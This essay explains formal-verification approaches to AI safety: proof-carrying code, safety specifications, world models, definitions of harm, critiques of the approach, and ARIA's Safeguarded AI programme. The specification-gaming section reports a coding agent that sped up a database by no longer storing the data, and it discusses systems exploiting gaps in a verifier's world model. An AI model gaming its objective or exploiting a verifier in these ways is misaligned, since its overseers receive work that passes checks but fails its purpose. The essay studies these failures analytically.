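Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a bolder proposal the year before in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets certain specifications. The hardware would check the proof before running the code. If terrorists wanted an AI to design and spread a virus, the design program would not run without a proof that its product was safe for humans, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require their own proofs.

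Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their argument relies partly on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, if there is no proof that getting in requires a password, some sequence of inputs must let an intruder in without one, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

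This works for a complete formal description of a computer. But an attacker with the physical machine may be able to heat the chip or bribe the person who installs it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, but the sensors also need specifications and domain assumptions.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of producing verified software into finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones, and they wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. AI agents have since proved properties of widely used libraries and of Signal's encryption, so the proofs now look much less difficult. Tegmark and Omohundro put off how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommended starting with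 easier properties, such as that nobody can log in without valid credentials.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming occurs when a trained system satisfies its stated objective in a way nobody intended. Developers train a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the score leaves something out, the system's score does not fall when it sacrifices that thing. For example, Lorica described a coding agent in 2026 that sped up a database by no longer storing the data.

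Conversation can correct a programmer who misunderstands a customer, but an AI system that games its objective may not have misunderstood anything. It may be able to explain correctly what a database is for and still omit the storage, because its training rewarded the score.

Search also makes gaps in a specification much more dangerous. Suppose one in 1,000 of the programs that pass the tests leaves out something essential, and that leaving it out makes the program the fastest. A programmer who writes one program has a 0.1% chance of making this mistake. If an agent generates 1,000 passing programs independently and keeps the fastest, its chance is

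1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 5,000 programs, it is over 99%. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They therefore want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, such as "at most one injury in ten million hours", so it gains nothing by pushing further. A goal like "as few complaints as possible" has no such limit and rewards an agent for hiding the complaints form.

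In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that feedback from a proof checker is much harder to game than tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. A program that memorises the test answers would fail the proof check, but a sorting program that always returns an empty list would still pass a weak specification that only requires the output to be in order. A system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may also exploit the world model by finding plans that are safe only in the model.

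Even with the right objective, training can produce a system that pursues a different one. A verifier has an advantage over attempts to inspect the system's goals because it checks the proposed action, and a provably safe action is acceptable whatever those goals are.

### A parser and an agent

"This parser never writes outside its buffer" and "this agent never harms its user" sound like similar guarantees. A parser is a program that works out the structure of a file, and a buffer is a block of memory set aside for data.

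| | Parser | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| R | No file can make the parser corrupt other data in memory | The user never comes to harm through the agent |
| S | Every write goes to an address inside the buffer | The agent makes no payment without approval, recommends no drug above the official maximum dose, and so on |
| D | The buffer is as big as the parser was told, and the processor behaves as modelled | The user understands what she approves, the official dose is safe for her, and nothing else the agent does can hurt her |

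If the buffer starts at address b and is n bytes long, the parser's S is

for every input x and every address a that the parser writes to while reading x, b ≤ a < b + n

Every term has an exact meaning inside the computer. The domain assumptions can be false, as the bug in Lean's runtime showed, but an engineer can test them. Once someone fixes the runtime, the assumption about buffer size becomes true for every program that uses that runtime.

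The agent's S can't mention harm directly, because the agent detects only messages and the results of its own actions. Developers have to choose limits the agent can obey, and D has to supply the assumptions under which those limits satisfy R. The last assumption in the table nearly restates R. Dalrymple and colleagues propose writing R itself in mathematics instead, which requires a world model that predicts what happens to a user after she reads an answer.

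Doing nothing can also be more harmful in an agent than in a parser. A parser that never writes anything is useless but satisfies both S and R. An agent that never responds satisfies every limit in the table, but a user who relied on it for insulin reminders could die.

### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formal definition of harm. It scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and compares each score with a default, which represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome scores below the default and a different action would have led to a better one.

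Suppose a user describes chest pain and the agent tells her to rest. She survives with lasting heart damage (a score of 0.4). If the agent had told her to call an ambulance, she would have recovered fully (0.9). With a default of 0.7, the agent harmed her. But if the default is what would have happened without the agent, and she would have ignored the pain and died (0), then the agent did her no harm, even though its advice was bad.

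The definition is precise, but somebody has to choose the default and the scores, and those choices decide the cases that people would argue about. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". Manipulation may be even harder to specify. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. A user's approval doesn't rule out manipulation, because a user whom an agent has talked into something may sincerely say that she is glad.

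One alternative is to learn the specification from people's choices, but even unlimited data often fits several explanations. If the cheapest flights always leave early, a traveller who books them may care about the price or the departure time. An agent that guesses wrong will book the wrong flight when an evening flight is the cheapest.

A conservative specification demands more than safety requires but is easier to define. For example, a medical agent could pass on only advice that a doctor had approved for the same symptoms. This rule doesn't require a definition of harm, but the agent would withhold a lot of useful advice. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts can also help. A collision is much easier to define than correct recognition of a pedestrian in every possible camera image.

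Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. An AI could show people the chest-pain case under both defaults and ask which verdict they meant. Similar questions helped developers judge AI-written code in the TiCoder study, and they would probably help here. They don't help when people understand the case and still disagree about the answer.

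### Proofs about a model of the world

The best-known critique of these proposals concerns the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) points out that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

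Dickson thinks the threats that worry people most are the hardest to model. He says a computer would have to simulate a new virus in a human body for years to predict precisely whether it is harmful. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need measurements of a real body to start from. Google scientists needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

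A reader replied that Dickson was attacking an exaggerated version of the proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The reader is right about this narrower proposal, because a machine could compare each order with a list, and a proof could show that it never makes anything on the list. But this relies on the domain assumption that the list contains every dangerous sequence, which is false for a virus that an AI has just invented. Dickson's objection still applies to Dalrymple and colleagues' longer example, where they ask for a limit on the risk from any given sequence, and to Tegmark and Omohundro's call for proof that designs are safe for humans.

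#### Probabilities and sets of possibilities

Dickson also says that advocates want to guarantee failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British programme based on these ideas, answered that a safety specification can itself contain probabilities. Uncertainty about the world model can enter the calculation too. If a system provably satisfies its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then the system satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

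(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a system that takes 1,000 steps a day, this gives 69% after a year if ε is one in a million, and 99.96% if ε is one in a billion. The result depends heavily on ε, and the mathematics provides no way to determine it. ε also has to hold for the actions the system actually chooses. If the system favours plans that look safe because the model is wrong about them, an error rate measured on typical actions will be too low.

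People are especially difficult to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list everything a person might do, without probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. A list that is too short will miss something that real people do, but if it includes pedestrians stepping into the road at any moment, the verifier may be unable to prove that a car is safe unless it is parked. Another critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that models can be both this cautious and useful. That seems too harsh for traffic, since the model can include a limit on how fast pedestrians move, but nobody has proposed a comparable limit on how a person may react to an argument.

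Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If its observations contradict the world model, a simpler backup should take over, because switching the system off can also be unsafe, for example when it is controlling a moving car.

#### Whether the problem has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular testing library, says that advocates haven't solved the problem but have "just moved it around a bit". They still have to convince him that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also considers neural networks far too large to verify. Their size matters less if the verifier checks only the network's proposed actions, as Dalrymple and colleagues allow.

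Their answer to the first objection is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. The record of formal methods partly supports this, since outsiders could read Chapar's false assumption about the network. But clearly written braking conditions didn't prevent the accident at Warsaw.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of carrying out dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But an AI needs only one working plan to do harm, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose. An AI's ability to predict events also doesn't give people a model they can audit.

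Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought only a superintelligence could help much against serious threats. That was too pessimistic for software, since the agents in Specula already write models of existing programs. They can correct a model by running the program thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas nobody can repeat an epidemic to correct a model of it.

His last objection is that even if a proof about a DNA machine is correct, a customer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes. If the product is a chatbot on a company's servers, she can't inspect it at all.

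### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, now directs. Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that its original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

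ARIA has since changed its plans twice. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million effort to train specialised AI for the task, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills. It moved the money into tools for writing and checking formal models. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

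ARIA's programme will now mostly test these ideas on software, where specifications are most exact and mistakes show up fastest. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model the physical world, and the first projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end. The team on one of them, which covers pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while developing its models. That gives some idea of how much work a world model takes, even for a fairly orderly business. Critics could still take the change as a sign that guarantees work only for narrow systems.

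The programme ends in 2027. Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so part of the work is on tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. She also acknowledges Dickson's point that users need a reason to believe a proof is about the system they have. Other teams are studying how people with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification.

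ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from code on millions of Android phones to the containment of AI agents. A containment specification might say that an agent can open only certain files and contact only certain addresses. Like the parser's buffer, those limits have exact meanings inside a computer, so developers could prove that even a very capable agent stays within them, without having to define harm. The agent could still tell its user anything through the channel it is allowed to use.
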